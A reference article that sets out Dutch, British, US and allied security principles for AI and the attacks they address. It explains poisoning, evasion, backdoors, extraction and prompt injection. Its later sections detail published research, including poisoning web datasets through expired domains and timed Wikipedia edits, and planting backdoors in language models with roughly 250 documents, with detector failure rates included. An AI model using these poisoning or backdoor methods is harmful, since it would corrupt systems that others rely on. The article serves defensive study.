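# Government security principles for defending AI systems against adversarial and supply-chain attacks

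## What are the security principles for AI, and which attacks do they answer?

Security principles for artificial intelligence (AI) are short sets of advice from intelligence and cyber security agencies on how to protect AI systems from deliberate attack. An AI system is a model together with the data, software, hardware and services that let it do a task. The model is a program learned from data, and its weights are the numbers set during training. Attackers may corrupt the data, tamper with the model, manipulate its outputs with crafted inputs or copy it. Researchers call both these attacks and the study of defences against them adversarial machine learning.

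The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an early set of principles, *Principles for the security of machine learning*, in 2022. The Dutch General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) followed in February 2023 with a brochure of about ten small pages that sets out five principles: maintaining the quality of the dataset, validating data, considering supply-chain security, making the model robust against attacks, and ensuring that people can audit it. Agencies in several other countries have since published longer guidance, much of which elaborates on one of these five principles.

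### How a model learns, and where an attacker can reach it

A simple spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an incoming email, and sends the email to the junk folder if the sum is above zero. If "prize" weighs +3, "transfer" +2, and "meeting", "minutes" and "agenda" −2 each, an email containing "prize" and "transfer" scores 5 and goes to the junk folder.

In the training stage, the developers collected old mails, asked people to label each one as spam or not, and ran a program to set the filter's weights. The program started every weight at zero and adjusted the weights whenever the filter's answer differed from the label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes training in general as adjusting a model to minimise a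 loss function, which measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones. The developers then tested the filter on mails they had kept back and installed it on a mail server. In the deployment stage, the weights usually stay fixed and the filter only answers queries, returning a verdict on each mail and sometimes its score.

An attacker can exploit each of these steps. If the filter keeps learning from users' clicks, spammers with many accounts can mark their own emails as "not spam", and the next round of training may lower the weight of "prize" from +3 to −1. Someone who can edit the weights file can add a nonsense word with a weight of −100. Every email that contains the word will then get through, and a test on ordinary email will not reveal the problem.

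Once the filter is running, an attacker needs no access to the files. Adding "meeting", "minutes" and "agenda" to the original spam lowers its score from 5 to −1. If the filter returns its score, a one-word email reveals that word's weight, so an attacker can copy the whole filter with one query per word. Because every weight started at zero, a nonzero weight for a secret project's code name shows that the name appeared in the training emails.

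Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they control: the training data, its labels, the model's weights, the source code, the inputs to the finished model, or only the right to send queries. They also sort attackers by how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about it, a strong assumption that researchers make to test the worst case. In a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing and uses the same interface as everyone else. Grey-box attacks lie in between. *Adversarial AI in het cyberdomein* (2023), from the Dutch research institute TNO, uses a stricter category, the "transparent box", where the attacker also knows which defences the owner uses.

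A person can read the spam filter's weights, but a modern model may have billions of them, few of which mean anything on their own, so a planted −100 would not stand out. More companies may also be involved in building a modern system. One may train a large language model, a model that produces text, on data from all over the internet. A second may fine-tune it, or train it further for a narrower purpose, and a third may build it into a product. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a weakness in the original model can then reach a wide range of products and users. Many of these products also fetch documents or web pages while answering, and anyone who can edit those pages can influence the model without sending it a query.

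### Why ordinary security is necessary and not enough

Security specialists want a computer system to have three properties. Confidentiality means it keeps information from people who have no right to it, integrity means its data and behaviour are what the owner intended, and availability means it works when people need it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) sets the same aims for AI in guidelines it issued jointly with agencies abroad. In the spam filter, the nonsense word breaks integrity and the leaked code name breaks confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks on availability, in which someone with ordinary query access sends inputs that make the model do an unusual amount of computation. The NCSC wrote as early as August 2022 that attackers had compromised all three properties in AI systems.

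Much of the defence is the same as for any other system. The attacker who plants a −100 has to reach a file, and passwords, access rights, logs and timely updates protect files whatever is in them. The AIVD therefore presents its five principles as an addition to general good practice and refers readers to its brochure on network security. The current edition, *Verdedigbaar Netwerk* (2024) ("Defensible Network"), starts from the premise that an attacker has to find only one way in, while the defender has to decide what to protect first across a whole organisation.

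These measures do little against an attacker who uses the system's normal inputs. An email that mentions an agenda is valid, contains no malicious code and breaks no access rule, so a firewall would let it through. There is also no faulty code to patch, because the weakness is in what the model has learned.

Cryptographers can prove that certain schemes are secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues write that nobody has comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms. They add that researchers have begun to publish results showing limits on how well common defences can ever work. Engineers therefore adopt most defences because they seem to work in practice, and these may fail as soon as somebody thinks of a better attack.

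### The AIVD brochure

The AIVD's communications security bureau, the Nationaal Bureau voor Verbindingsbeveiliging (NBV), or National Communications Security Agency (NCSA) in English, wrote the brochure. The bureau helps the Dutch government, vital sectors and companies protect sensitive information, including state secrets, against foreign states and other patient, well-resourced attackers. It published the brochure in Dutch, as the AIVD's *AI-systemen*, and in English. The AIVD's *AI systems* (2023) summarises it on the service's website.

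The bureau wrote for AI experts and security experts in the same organisation, with the stated purpose of getting them to talk to each other. Research cited by the NCSC suggests they need to. In these studies, many machine-learning practitioners did not know the specific weaknesses of their algorithms or lacked the tools to assess them. The NCSC adds that data science courses do not always teach security.

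The AIVD credits its own experience and information from partners, naming TNO and the British NCSC. The NCSC's influence is clear in one sentence of the Dutch text, on giving context and structure for design decisions and for judging the specific threats to a system, which is close to a translation of a sentence in the NCSC's introduction. TNO's white paper also distinguishes five kinds of attack and relates them to the phases of a model's life. TNO cautions that researchers do not yet fully agree on how to classify the attacks, a caveat that applies to every such list.

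Under dataset quality, the AIVD asks whether the data is well structured, whether you know where it came from, whether anyone has tampered with it, and whether you can find the elements that harm the model's performance. Validation covers data from outside. If a supplier adds different labels, for example, the model may become less accurate even though its owner has changed nothing. The AIVD therefore recommends continuous monitoring and less dependence on any single source. The two principles overlap a good deal, and differ mainly in that validation has to continue for as long as outside data keeps arriving.

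Supply-chain security concerns models and data made by others. The AIVD considers it safest to build the model yourself or be able to assess it, but acknowledges that this takes a lot of knowledge, skill and time. Organisations that lack the data or computing power should look at what guarantees a supplier offers, check samples of what they receive, and prefer suppliers they trust.

Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps working when inputs are unusual, data changes or people try to abuse it. The AIVD notes that the preceding principles already contribute to robustness, and adds that developers can train the model on manipulated examples (adversarial training), build detectors for manipulated inputs, and limit how many queries a user may send in a given time (rate limiting). The AIVD also recommends red teaming, in which a team attacks the system with the owner's permission.

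The last principle, auditability, means knowing why a model gives the answers it does. The AIVD gives the example of an image classifier that seems to recognise horses but may be responding to an inconspicuous watermark on the horse photographs. A developer who understands how the model works can write checks and test cases for such mistakes.

The AIVD gives two reasons for not including a checklist in its brochure. A checklist might make organisations think they are finished once they have ticked every box, even though AI and the attacks on it keep changing. And no list of measures makes every organisation safe. The AIVD wants risk management to guide security, with organisations asking what happens if the model fails or is stolen, deciding how much of that risk is acceptable, and applying strict measures where it is not. By that reasoning, a company whose spam filter lets some junk through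 can accept a good deal of risk, while the operator of a scanner meant to find weapons in transit goods, another of the AIVD's examples, can accept very little.

The NCSC gives the same advice in almost the same words, but is more concrete about how to begin. It tells designers to imagine that the model's error rate suddenly rises, then work out how they would notice without relying on the model and what the rest of the system would do. The safeguard may be a fixed rule outside the model or a person who checks its output.

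Later work has strengthened the case against a one-time checklist. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST presents the proof as support for a security model in which owners continuously monitor and update their AI systems. The drawback of this open-ended approach is that two organisations can both follow the five principles in good faith and do very different things, and an outsider has no fixed standard for judging whether either has done enough.

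### The five attacks

In a poisoning attack, someone alters the data, the algorithm or the model so that the system misbehaves. The AIVD gives the example of a spam filter that starts classifying malicious links as safe. The attacker can inject false data, change existing data or disrupt the labelling. The AIVD says this requires write access to at least part of the data, which is true for a company that trains on its own records. A developer who gathers training text from the public web is more exposed, because the attacker only needs to control a page that the developer will collect.

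An input attack, which most of the literature calls evasion, changes what goes into an AI system without changing the system itself. For example, a post-it note on a road sign can make a self-driving car misread the sign. The change can be too small for people to notice, which makes detection very hard.

Evasion is also the attack for which Vassilev and colleagues have the most evidence from outside the laboratory, and the methods are often crude. ID.me, whose face recognition several US state agencies used to verify people's identity, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures or videos of someone else. Researchers also examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 in which attackers had manipulated the image. The attackers had cropped, masked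 or blurred the images rather than using the mathematical optimisation common in research papers.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. The AIVD gives the hypothetical example of a criminal organisation that wants its cars to pass a licence-plate reader unrecognised. An accomplice gets into the developers' system while they are building the reader and teaches the reader to ignore plates with a particular mark, which the criminals then put on their own plates. The attacker usually has to plant the backdoor and later present the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that, among the attacks they catalogue, only backdoors require control of both the training data and the later inputs, although an attacker who controls the source code can plant one too. A model downloaded from elsewhere may already contain a backdoor, which can survive further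 training on the new owner's data. The AIVD considers a well-made backdoor very hard, perhaps impossible, to discover.

The AIVD's fourth category covers two attacks, reverse engineering and model inversion. In reverse engineering, more commonly called model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out how it behaves, until they can run a copy. They may want the copy itself, if the model is valuable intellectual property, or they may use it to search unobserved for inputs that fool the original. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct the training data. The AIVD judges that owners can hardly detect either attack.

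Inference attacks, the last category, seek only to establish whether a particular record was in the training data, which most researchers call membership inference. In the AIVD's first example, an attacker wants to know whether a face recognition model was trained on a particular photograph of a person. In its second, someone who has a person's name, address and telephone number uses a model to recover that person's bank account number or citizen service number. This goes further than membership inference, because the attacker obtains new data. Vassilev and colleagues treat it as a separate attack, attribute inference. It is about as close to inversion as to the face recognition example, so the AIVD's last two categories are not sharply separated.

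### How the NCSC, NIST and MITRE sort the same attacks

The NCSC has since revised its principles. The new version, *Machine learning principles*, uses only three classes of attack: evasion, poisoning and privacy. Backdoors fall under poisoning because corrupted training data is a common way to plant them. Extraction, inversion and membership inference fall under privacy because in each case the attacker learns something confidential by querying the model.

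The NIST taxonomy (current edition AI 100-2 E2025) first groups attacks by the attacker's objective. Its main headings are privacy, integrity and availability. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" instead of the usual security term "confidentiality" because their field uses it both for stealing a model's weights and for exposing the people in its training data. For generative AI, which produces text or images, they add misuse, in which the attacker tries to get around the owner's restrictions on the model, for instance to obtain harmful instructions that a chatbot should withhold.

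| AIVD | Usual term | NCSC class | Objective in Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Poisoning | Poisoning | Integrity or availability |
| Input attack | Evasion | Evasion | Integrity |
| Backdoor | Backdoor | Poisoning | Integrity; in generative AI also privacy |
| Reverse engineering | Model extraction | Privacy | Privacy |
| Inversion | Model inversion | Privacy | Privacy |
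| Inference | Membership inference | Privacy | Privacy |
| Not named | Prompt injection | Evasion | Availability, integrity, privacy or misuse |

Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction although its operator or user did not intend it as one. For example, a web page might contain a sentence telling any AI assistant that reads it to forward the user's mail. Vassilev and colleagues trace the problem to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. The AIVD brochure, which appeared about three months after the release of ChatGPT, does not mention prompt injection. Nearly all its examples are systems that classify mails, road signs, plates, faces or malware. A later Dutch publication on generative AI, by the AIVD and the RDI (the national inspectorate for digital infrastructure), continues the earlier work. The NCSC classes prompt injection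 as evasion, which is defensible because the attacker changes only the input. The NIST table of objectives gives a better idea of the stakes, because an injected instruction can serve almost any purpose.

NIST also gives each attack a number so that other documents can refer to it exactly. Evasion, for example, is NISTAML.022, which falls under integrity violations (NISTAML.02). The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) uses these numbers in its supply-chain guidance to map risks to the NIST taxonomy where it can. It also maps the guidance as a whole to *ATLAS* (2020), a public knowledge base that the US non-profit MITRE last updated in 2026.

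ATLAS groups an attacker's moves into tactics. One tactic, "AI Model Access", covers ways of gaining access to a model, up to full knowledge of its internals. The entries come from real incidents, red-team demonstrations and academic research, so a technique's presence in ATLAS does not prove that criminals use it. ATLAS is probably more useful to a security team that wants to rehearse an attack, while the NIST taxonomy is better for deciding what a given defence is meant to protect.

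All these lists are still changing. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, a further NCSC paper divides the field into seven classes, including attacks on the hardware that runs a model, a category the AIVD does not have. The NCSC also concedes in that paper that many defences specific to machine learning are neither mature nor widely used.

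In the United States, NIST released *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft of the next edition of its taxonomy, on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft replaces "AI" with "SI", short for Super Intelligence, the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to use. The term does not indicate how capable a system is. The substantive change is the attention to agents, systems in which a model takes actions such as browsing the web or running commands. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes attacks on agents as the focus of the draft, which has a separate index for them.

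### Which principle answers which attack

The AIVD warns that its five principles and five attacks do not match one to one. The table below is this reference's own reading of how they relate. "Explicit" means the AIVD connects the measure with the attack in its brochure, and "implied" means the connection follows from what the measure does. The last row adds prompt injection, where every link has to be inferred.

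| Attack | Dataset quality | Data validation | Supply-chain security | Robustness | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Explicit: known origin, checks for tampering | Implied: watching for changed labels | Implied: spot checks on outside data | Explicit: red teaming | Implied: test cases that expose wrong reasons |
| Evasion | Explicit: processing data so that it is harder to manipulate | None | None | Explicit: adversarial training, detectors, red teaming | Implied: finding the details a model relies on |
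| Backdoor | Implied: removing examples that carry a trigger | Implied: checking outside data for triggers | Explicit: building or assessing the model, trusted suppliers | Explicit: red teaming | Implied: test cases, if someone suspects the trigger |
| Model extraction and inversion | None | None | None | Explicit: rate limiting, red teaming | None |
| Membership inference | None | None | None | Explicit: rate limiting, red teaming | None |
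| Prompt injection | None | None | None | Implied: detectors, red teaming | None |

Every column has an answer to poisoning, as expected, since two of the five principles are about data. Some of the other entries are weaker than they look. Red teaming appears throughout the robustness column because the AIVD suggests that the team try all five attacks, but red teaming only finds weaknesses and does not repair them. Test cases are unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

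The NCSC advises minimising an adversary's knowledge, a principle that would fill some of the gaps in the lower rows and has no counterpart among the Dutch five. Attackers often begin with reconnaissance, and if a company announces which public model it has fine-tuned, they can develop an attack on that model and then try it on the company's version. This advice conflicts somewhat with auditability, because information that helps an auditor understand a model may also help an attacker. The NCSC recommends weighing the benefit of each disclosure against its risk.

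Rate limiting is therefore the brochure's only preventive measure against extraction, inversion and membership inference. Vassilev and colleagues list query limits among the defences against extraction, but warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around them. Such attackers include the foreign intelligence services that the NBV exists to keep out.

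## How can an organisation tell whether its data is sound?

To apply the AIVD's principles of dataset quality and data validation, an organisation needs to know both whether it holds the same data that its source published and whether that data was sound to begin with. These questions are easy to confuse. If a supplier of spam examples employs a dishonest labeller, every customer may receive an exact copy of a dataset that contains false labels.

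The AIVD raises both questions but offers few methods for answering them. *AI Data Security* (2025) gives much more detail. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote this information sheet with two other US agencies, CISA and the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers data obtained from others, deliberate poisoning, and data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually diverges from the data it learned from.

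### Checking that nothing has changed

A provenance record shows where each item of data came from and what people have done to it since. The NSA recommends keeping these records in a signed database where staff can add entries but cannot alter earlier ones, so that no single person can manipulate the data unnoticed.

An organisation can build such a ledger with hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit code, and changing one letter of the file gives an entirely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If each entry in the ledger includes the hash of the previous one, someone who rewrites entry 39 also has to rewrite entry 40 and everything after it. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash will notice the change.

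Hashes protect the data files in the same way. The publisher computes a file's hash and publishes it. The customer computes the hash of the file it receives and compares the two. If the hashes differ, the file has changed.

An attacker who can replace a file on the publisher's server may also be able to replace the hash next to it. Digital signatures let customers detect this. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and customers check the signature with a matching public key from an authority they trust. The attacker can still post a new hash but cannot produce a valid signature for it. The NSA recommends that publishers sign the original data, that anyone who later revises it sign the revision, and that both use quantum-resistant signature schemes. Developers can sign model files in the same way. A dishonest employee with a valid key can still sign a bad revision, but investigators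 will know whose key was used.

The same rules apply to a developer's own edits. If developers create extra training examples by cropping or flipping images, and keep the results, the NSA advises storing each one as a new entry with a note of the change. Developers should verify the database's certificate before every training run, and if the check fails, they should stop the run and audit the whole database. The agencies accept that an append-only database is not always feasible, because organisations sometimes have to delete old material.

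NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, New Zealand's edition of the Australian supply-chain guidance, recommends keeping new data from outside the organisation on dedicated, isolated computers, scanning it automatically for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and moving it to internal systems only after it passes. This quarantine mainly protects the organisation's other systems, and how well it protects the model depends on how good the scans are.

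None of this does much about people with legitimate access, such as the contractors who label training data. A simple precaution is to have three randomly chosen people label each item and accept the majority answer. If an attacker controls 5% of the labellers, they decide 5% of the labels when one person labels each item. With three people per item, the attacker needs to control at least two of them, which happens for 3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³ of the items, or about 0.7%. The developer pays for three times as many labels, and the attacker still decides about 725 items in a set of 100,000. Limiting how many items any one person or account can label reduces the damage further, but only if the attacker cannot open more accounts.

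Finally, a customer can ask the supplier for a guarantee. The NSA advises customers to consider requiring formal certification that a dataset or model is free from *known* compromised data, but a supplier who has never looked for poisoned data can honestly sign that. A more useful request in the same sheet is for suppliers to describe how they filter their data and provide test results showing that the filtering works, since a customer can at least assess those. But the agencies call filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and say they cannot yet prescribe precise methods, so it is unclear what test results a customer should accept.

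### Buying expired web addresses

The sheet's warnings about web data come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Earlier research had mostly assumed that an attacker could change a dataset and studied the consequences, whereas Carlini and colleagues investigated how an attacker could make such changes.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make it hard to distribute the images themselves. Users download the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list. In the meantime, some domain names expire, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. This attack is called split-view poisoning because the user gets a different image from the one the maintainers saw.

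Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten such datasets and checked what the expired ones would cost. They found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for less than $60 a year. In COYO-700M, which has more than 700 million images, that is at least 70,000 images. Newly published datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000.

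To find out how many images an attacker needs, the team replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of another dataset, LAION-400M, and trained a model on it. They chose images with suitable captions on domains that together cost no more than $1,000. The model then put a chosen image in the wrong category in 60% of attempts. Attempts to make a safety filter mark a harmless image as indecent succeeded more than 90% of the time. The NSA repeats both prices, $60 and roughly $1,000, and concludes that even attackers with few resources pose a viable threat.

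The team bought six expired domains per dataset and counted the requests they received. They returned an error message to every visitor, so they did not poison anyone's data. Over six months they logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way and found none.

There is still little evidence of real attacks. NCSC-NZ states that joint reporting on AI data security has "confirmed" that adversaries are already poisoning training data, and refers readers to the 2025 sheet. In that sheet, the agencies describe poisoning as something malicious actors do, but they do not name any incidents.

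A hash check stops split-view poisoning. The maintainers compute a hash of each picture when they add it to the list, and the download program discards any picture whose hash no longer matches. If a domain's new owner replaces a picture, the replacement doesn't reach the training set. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, who added these hashes to six datasets. The team also wrote a hash check for the most popular download program.

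However, the check can also discard many harmless pictures. The team still had the original pictures from a dataset of 3.3 million images collected in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the addresses still returned a picture, but only 1.1 million of these matched the original hash. Most of the others had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing or recompressing its pictures. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the surviving pictures to exclude perhaps a handful of bad ones. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when a picture changes only slightly, would save most of the discarded pictures, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that keeps the old perceptual hash.

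People also have to check the hashes. Two older face datasets had included them for years, but only one of the most popular download scripts the team examined for each dataset checked them. Three large datasets released after the team first published its findings had no hashes.

Even if everyone checks a hash, it cannot show whether the original content was sound. If a picture was already poisoned when the maintainers first saw it, its hash will match as long as the picture is unchanged. NCSC-NZ states that hashes and signatures verify data against its source and do not cover changes made before publication.

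### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

Frontrunning poisoning exploits this gap. Many language models learn from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Volunteers undo about half of all bad edits within five minutes, so vandalising an article at a random moment will probably achieve nothing. But developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes twice a month, and a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy even if a volunteer removes it from the site a minute later.

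Carlini and colleagues showed that the timing is predictable. The snapshot program copies articles in order of their identification numbers, at about the same speed each time. If it copied an article 5 hours and 10 minutes into the last snapshot, it will probably reach that article at the same point in the next one. Their predictions were mostly within 30 minutes of the best available estimate of the true time. An attacker has to edit the article before the program copies it, but not so early that volunteers have time to undo the edit. The team calculated that with the best compromise on timing, 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot.

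The NSA overstates this 6.5% figure by reporting it as the share of Wikipedia that attackers could successfully poison. The team inferred it from public records of past edits, without editing any pages themselves, and they write that blocked accounts and limits on the rate of editing would probably keep a real attacker well below it. But their estimate assumes a single attempt per article, and a determined attacker could try again. Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages the team studied, 22 were more vulnerable than English, and the median was 8.2%.

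A hash cannot reveal the poisoning, because every user downloads the same poisoned snapshot and the hash matches. The defence has to come before the snapshot is released, and both the team and the NSA recommend making the attacker keep a malicious edit in place for longer. Wikipedia could copy its articles into the snapshot in random order. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo a bad edit, so if the snapshot took 24 hours, an attacker who could not predict the order would fail on about 1 − 2.5/24, or roughly 90%, of the articles. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Both measures depend on someone recognising the edit as bad, so they will not catch a change that looks reasonable to a human reader but affects what a model learns.

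### The rest of the web

Common Crawl is a huge public archive of web pages from which developers take most of their training text. Unlike Wikipedia, it has no editors to review its pages, and no trusted original exists to compare them with. The NSA suggests relying on consensus, for example by accepting an image's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. It advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly. Developers of large language models can hardly follow that advice; Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, for example, a large open training set.

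An attacker who posts text on the open web cannot be sure that it will end up in a model's training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds for comments under web pages. The researchers took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. On their own copies of these pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones and ran the pages through the usual processing. The poisoned comment survived the conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13% of all pages.

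At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset has to try about 190,000 pages, most of which have no comment section. Targeting only pages that have one would take about 6,300 postings, provided the sites accepted them and the crawler visited the pages. Spammers already post on that scale with automated tools. The same tools weaken the consensus approach, because an attacker who can post a claim on thousands of sites can make it look widely accepted.

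### Inspecting the content

Records and hashes cannot show that data was sound to begin with, so an organisation also has to check the data itself. The NSA recommends anomaly detection, in which a program looks for items that are statistically unlike the rest and removes them before training. Detection rates can vary widely between attacks, and a defender does not know in advance which attack to expect. *RPP* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned samples, reports that one detector caught 93.1% of the poisoned samples in an attack known as BadNets but only 12.1% in one known as Narcissus. Another detector, ASSET, caught 92.1% in Narcissus but only 52.9% in a third attack, Sleeper Agent.

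False alarms are also a problem at web scale. Against BadNets, the first detector wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean samples. If the same rates held for a dataset of 700 million items, 70,000 of them poisoned, the detector would flag about 65,000 poisoned items and 39 million clean ones, far too many for people to review. The developer could discard every flagged item and lose less than 6% of the data, but nearly 5,000 poisoned items would remain, and Carlini and colleagues needed only 1,000.

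Filtering removes whole categories of material, such as pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or poor writing. Most of these filters are designed to improve quality and have little effect on poison that reads like normal text. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the team did not consider significant.

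Deduplication removes repeated items. A program can find exact copies by comparing hashes, and near-copies by measuring how much text two documents share. This stops an attacker who posts the same document 250 times, but not one who writes 250 different documents, which is now easy with a language model. Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents did not change how many of their comments survived, presumably because each comment was on a different page. Deduplication can also interfere with the consensus approach, so a developer who wants to use both should count how many sites carry an item before deleting the copies.

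An ensemble is a group of models that vote on each answer. If a developer splits the data into ten parts and trains one model on each, poisoned data in one part corrupts only one model's vote. The NSA recommends ensembles for this reason. NCSC-NZ also suggests comparing the models' outputs, since a model that often disagrees with the others may point to a bad batch of data. It adds that the method needs more resources, so it may not be practical for lower-risk uses. An ensemble gives no protection if all the models learn from the same poisoned data, and splitting the data leaves each model with less training data.

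The AIVD also mentions data transformations and gradient shaping, without explaining either. A data transformation alters every training item slightly, for example by cropping and recompressing images or rephrasing text, to try to destroy a trigger that depends on exact details. Graf and colleagues tested this by automatically rewriting text. Rewriting removed poison that consisted of gibberish or repeated instructions, but it preserved about two-thirds of the poison that made a claim, such as that one company's cars are better than another's, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

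Gradient shaping changes the training process instead of the data. For each example, the training program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's error on that example. It then averages the gradients of a batch of examples and adjusts the weights a little in that direction. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and so pull the weights further than the others do. Gradient shaping limits this by clipping, which shortens any gradient g that is longer than a chosen limit C:

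g′ = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. With C = 1, the gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is. The gradient (6, 8) has length 10 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but length 1. In a batch of 100 examples, this second gradient can now shift the average by at most 0.01 instead of 0.1. The program then adds random noise in proportion to C, which obscures any influence a single example still has. Differential privacy, a technique for protecting the people in the training data, is based on the same method.

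Clipping limits each example separately, so an attacker can compensate by adding more of them. It also weakens the influence of rare but genuine examples. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, analysed this trade-off in a simplified model, using a cut-off τ that works in the same way as C. A higher cut-off preserves more of what the rare examples teach but gives poison more influence. Suppose the error from losing rare examples shrinks in proportion to τ^(−β) and the error from poison grows in proportion to ετ^γ, where ε is the share of poisoned data and β and γ depend on the kind of data and attack. The two errors are then of similar size when

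τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ))

If β and γ are both 1, the best cut-off is around 100 when 0.01% of the data is poisoned and around 10 when 1% is poisoned. Choosing the cut-off is difficult in practice because a defender does not know ε, the fraction of the data that is poisoned.

### Can clean data outnumber the poison?

The NSA also suggests adding more clean data as a defence. If there are few poisoned examples, the clean data is meant to "outnumber" them until the model "forgets" them. Until recently, most researchers also measured poison as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, larger models should be safer because they learn from more data, so an attacker would have to write millions of documents to maintain the same percentage.

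Five months after the sheet came out, a large experiment contradicted this assumption for one important kind of attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, run by researchers mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They normally gave each model about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per weight, so the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions.

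Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the models to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it during training using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

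The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it succeeded at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The team tested the official advice most directly by also training the two smaller sizes on half and on double the normal amount of clean text. The backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time.

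The team obtained similar results for fine-tuning. They trained a finished chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests, and mixed in examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. A likely reason is that the trigger never occurs in the clean data, so training on that data does little to change how the model responds to it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned data.

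The figure of 250 has not been shown to be a general threshold. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion weights or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When they continued training some poisoned models on clean text alone, a similar backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied for reasons they could not explain.

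*SilentCall* (2026) fills in some of these gaps. It covers 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, in which the planted behaviour was a hidden call to an outside tool. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but this attack needed more of them. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common only at about 1,000.

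In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent carries out an attacker's command. They poisoned only the text used in the first stage of training and kept all later stages clean. The backdoor survived the later stages, and it was stronger in larger models, up to the 4 billion weights they tested. It was much weaker with fewer poisoned documents, and rarely worked with 2,500, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment.

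Graf and colleagues found the opposite relationship with size for a different kind of poison, which made models favour one company over another without any trigger. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one about ten times larger kept less than 15%. The two results may not conflict, because ordinary fine-tuning data could well change a model's general preferences without changing its response to a rare trigger. But they do suggest that how a poison's effect varies with model size depends a lot on what the poison is meant to do.

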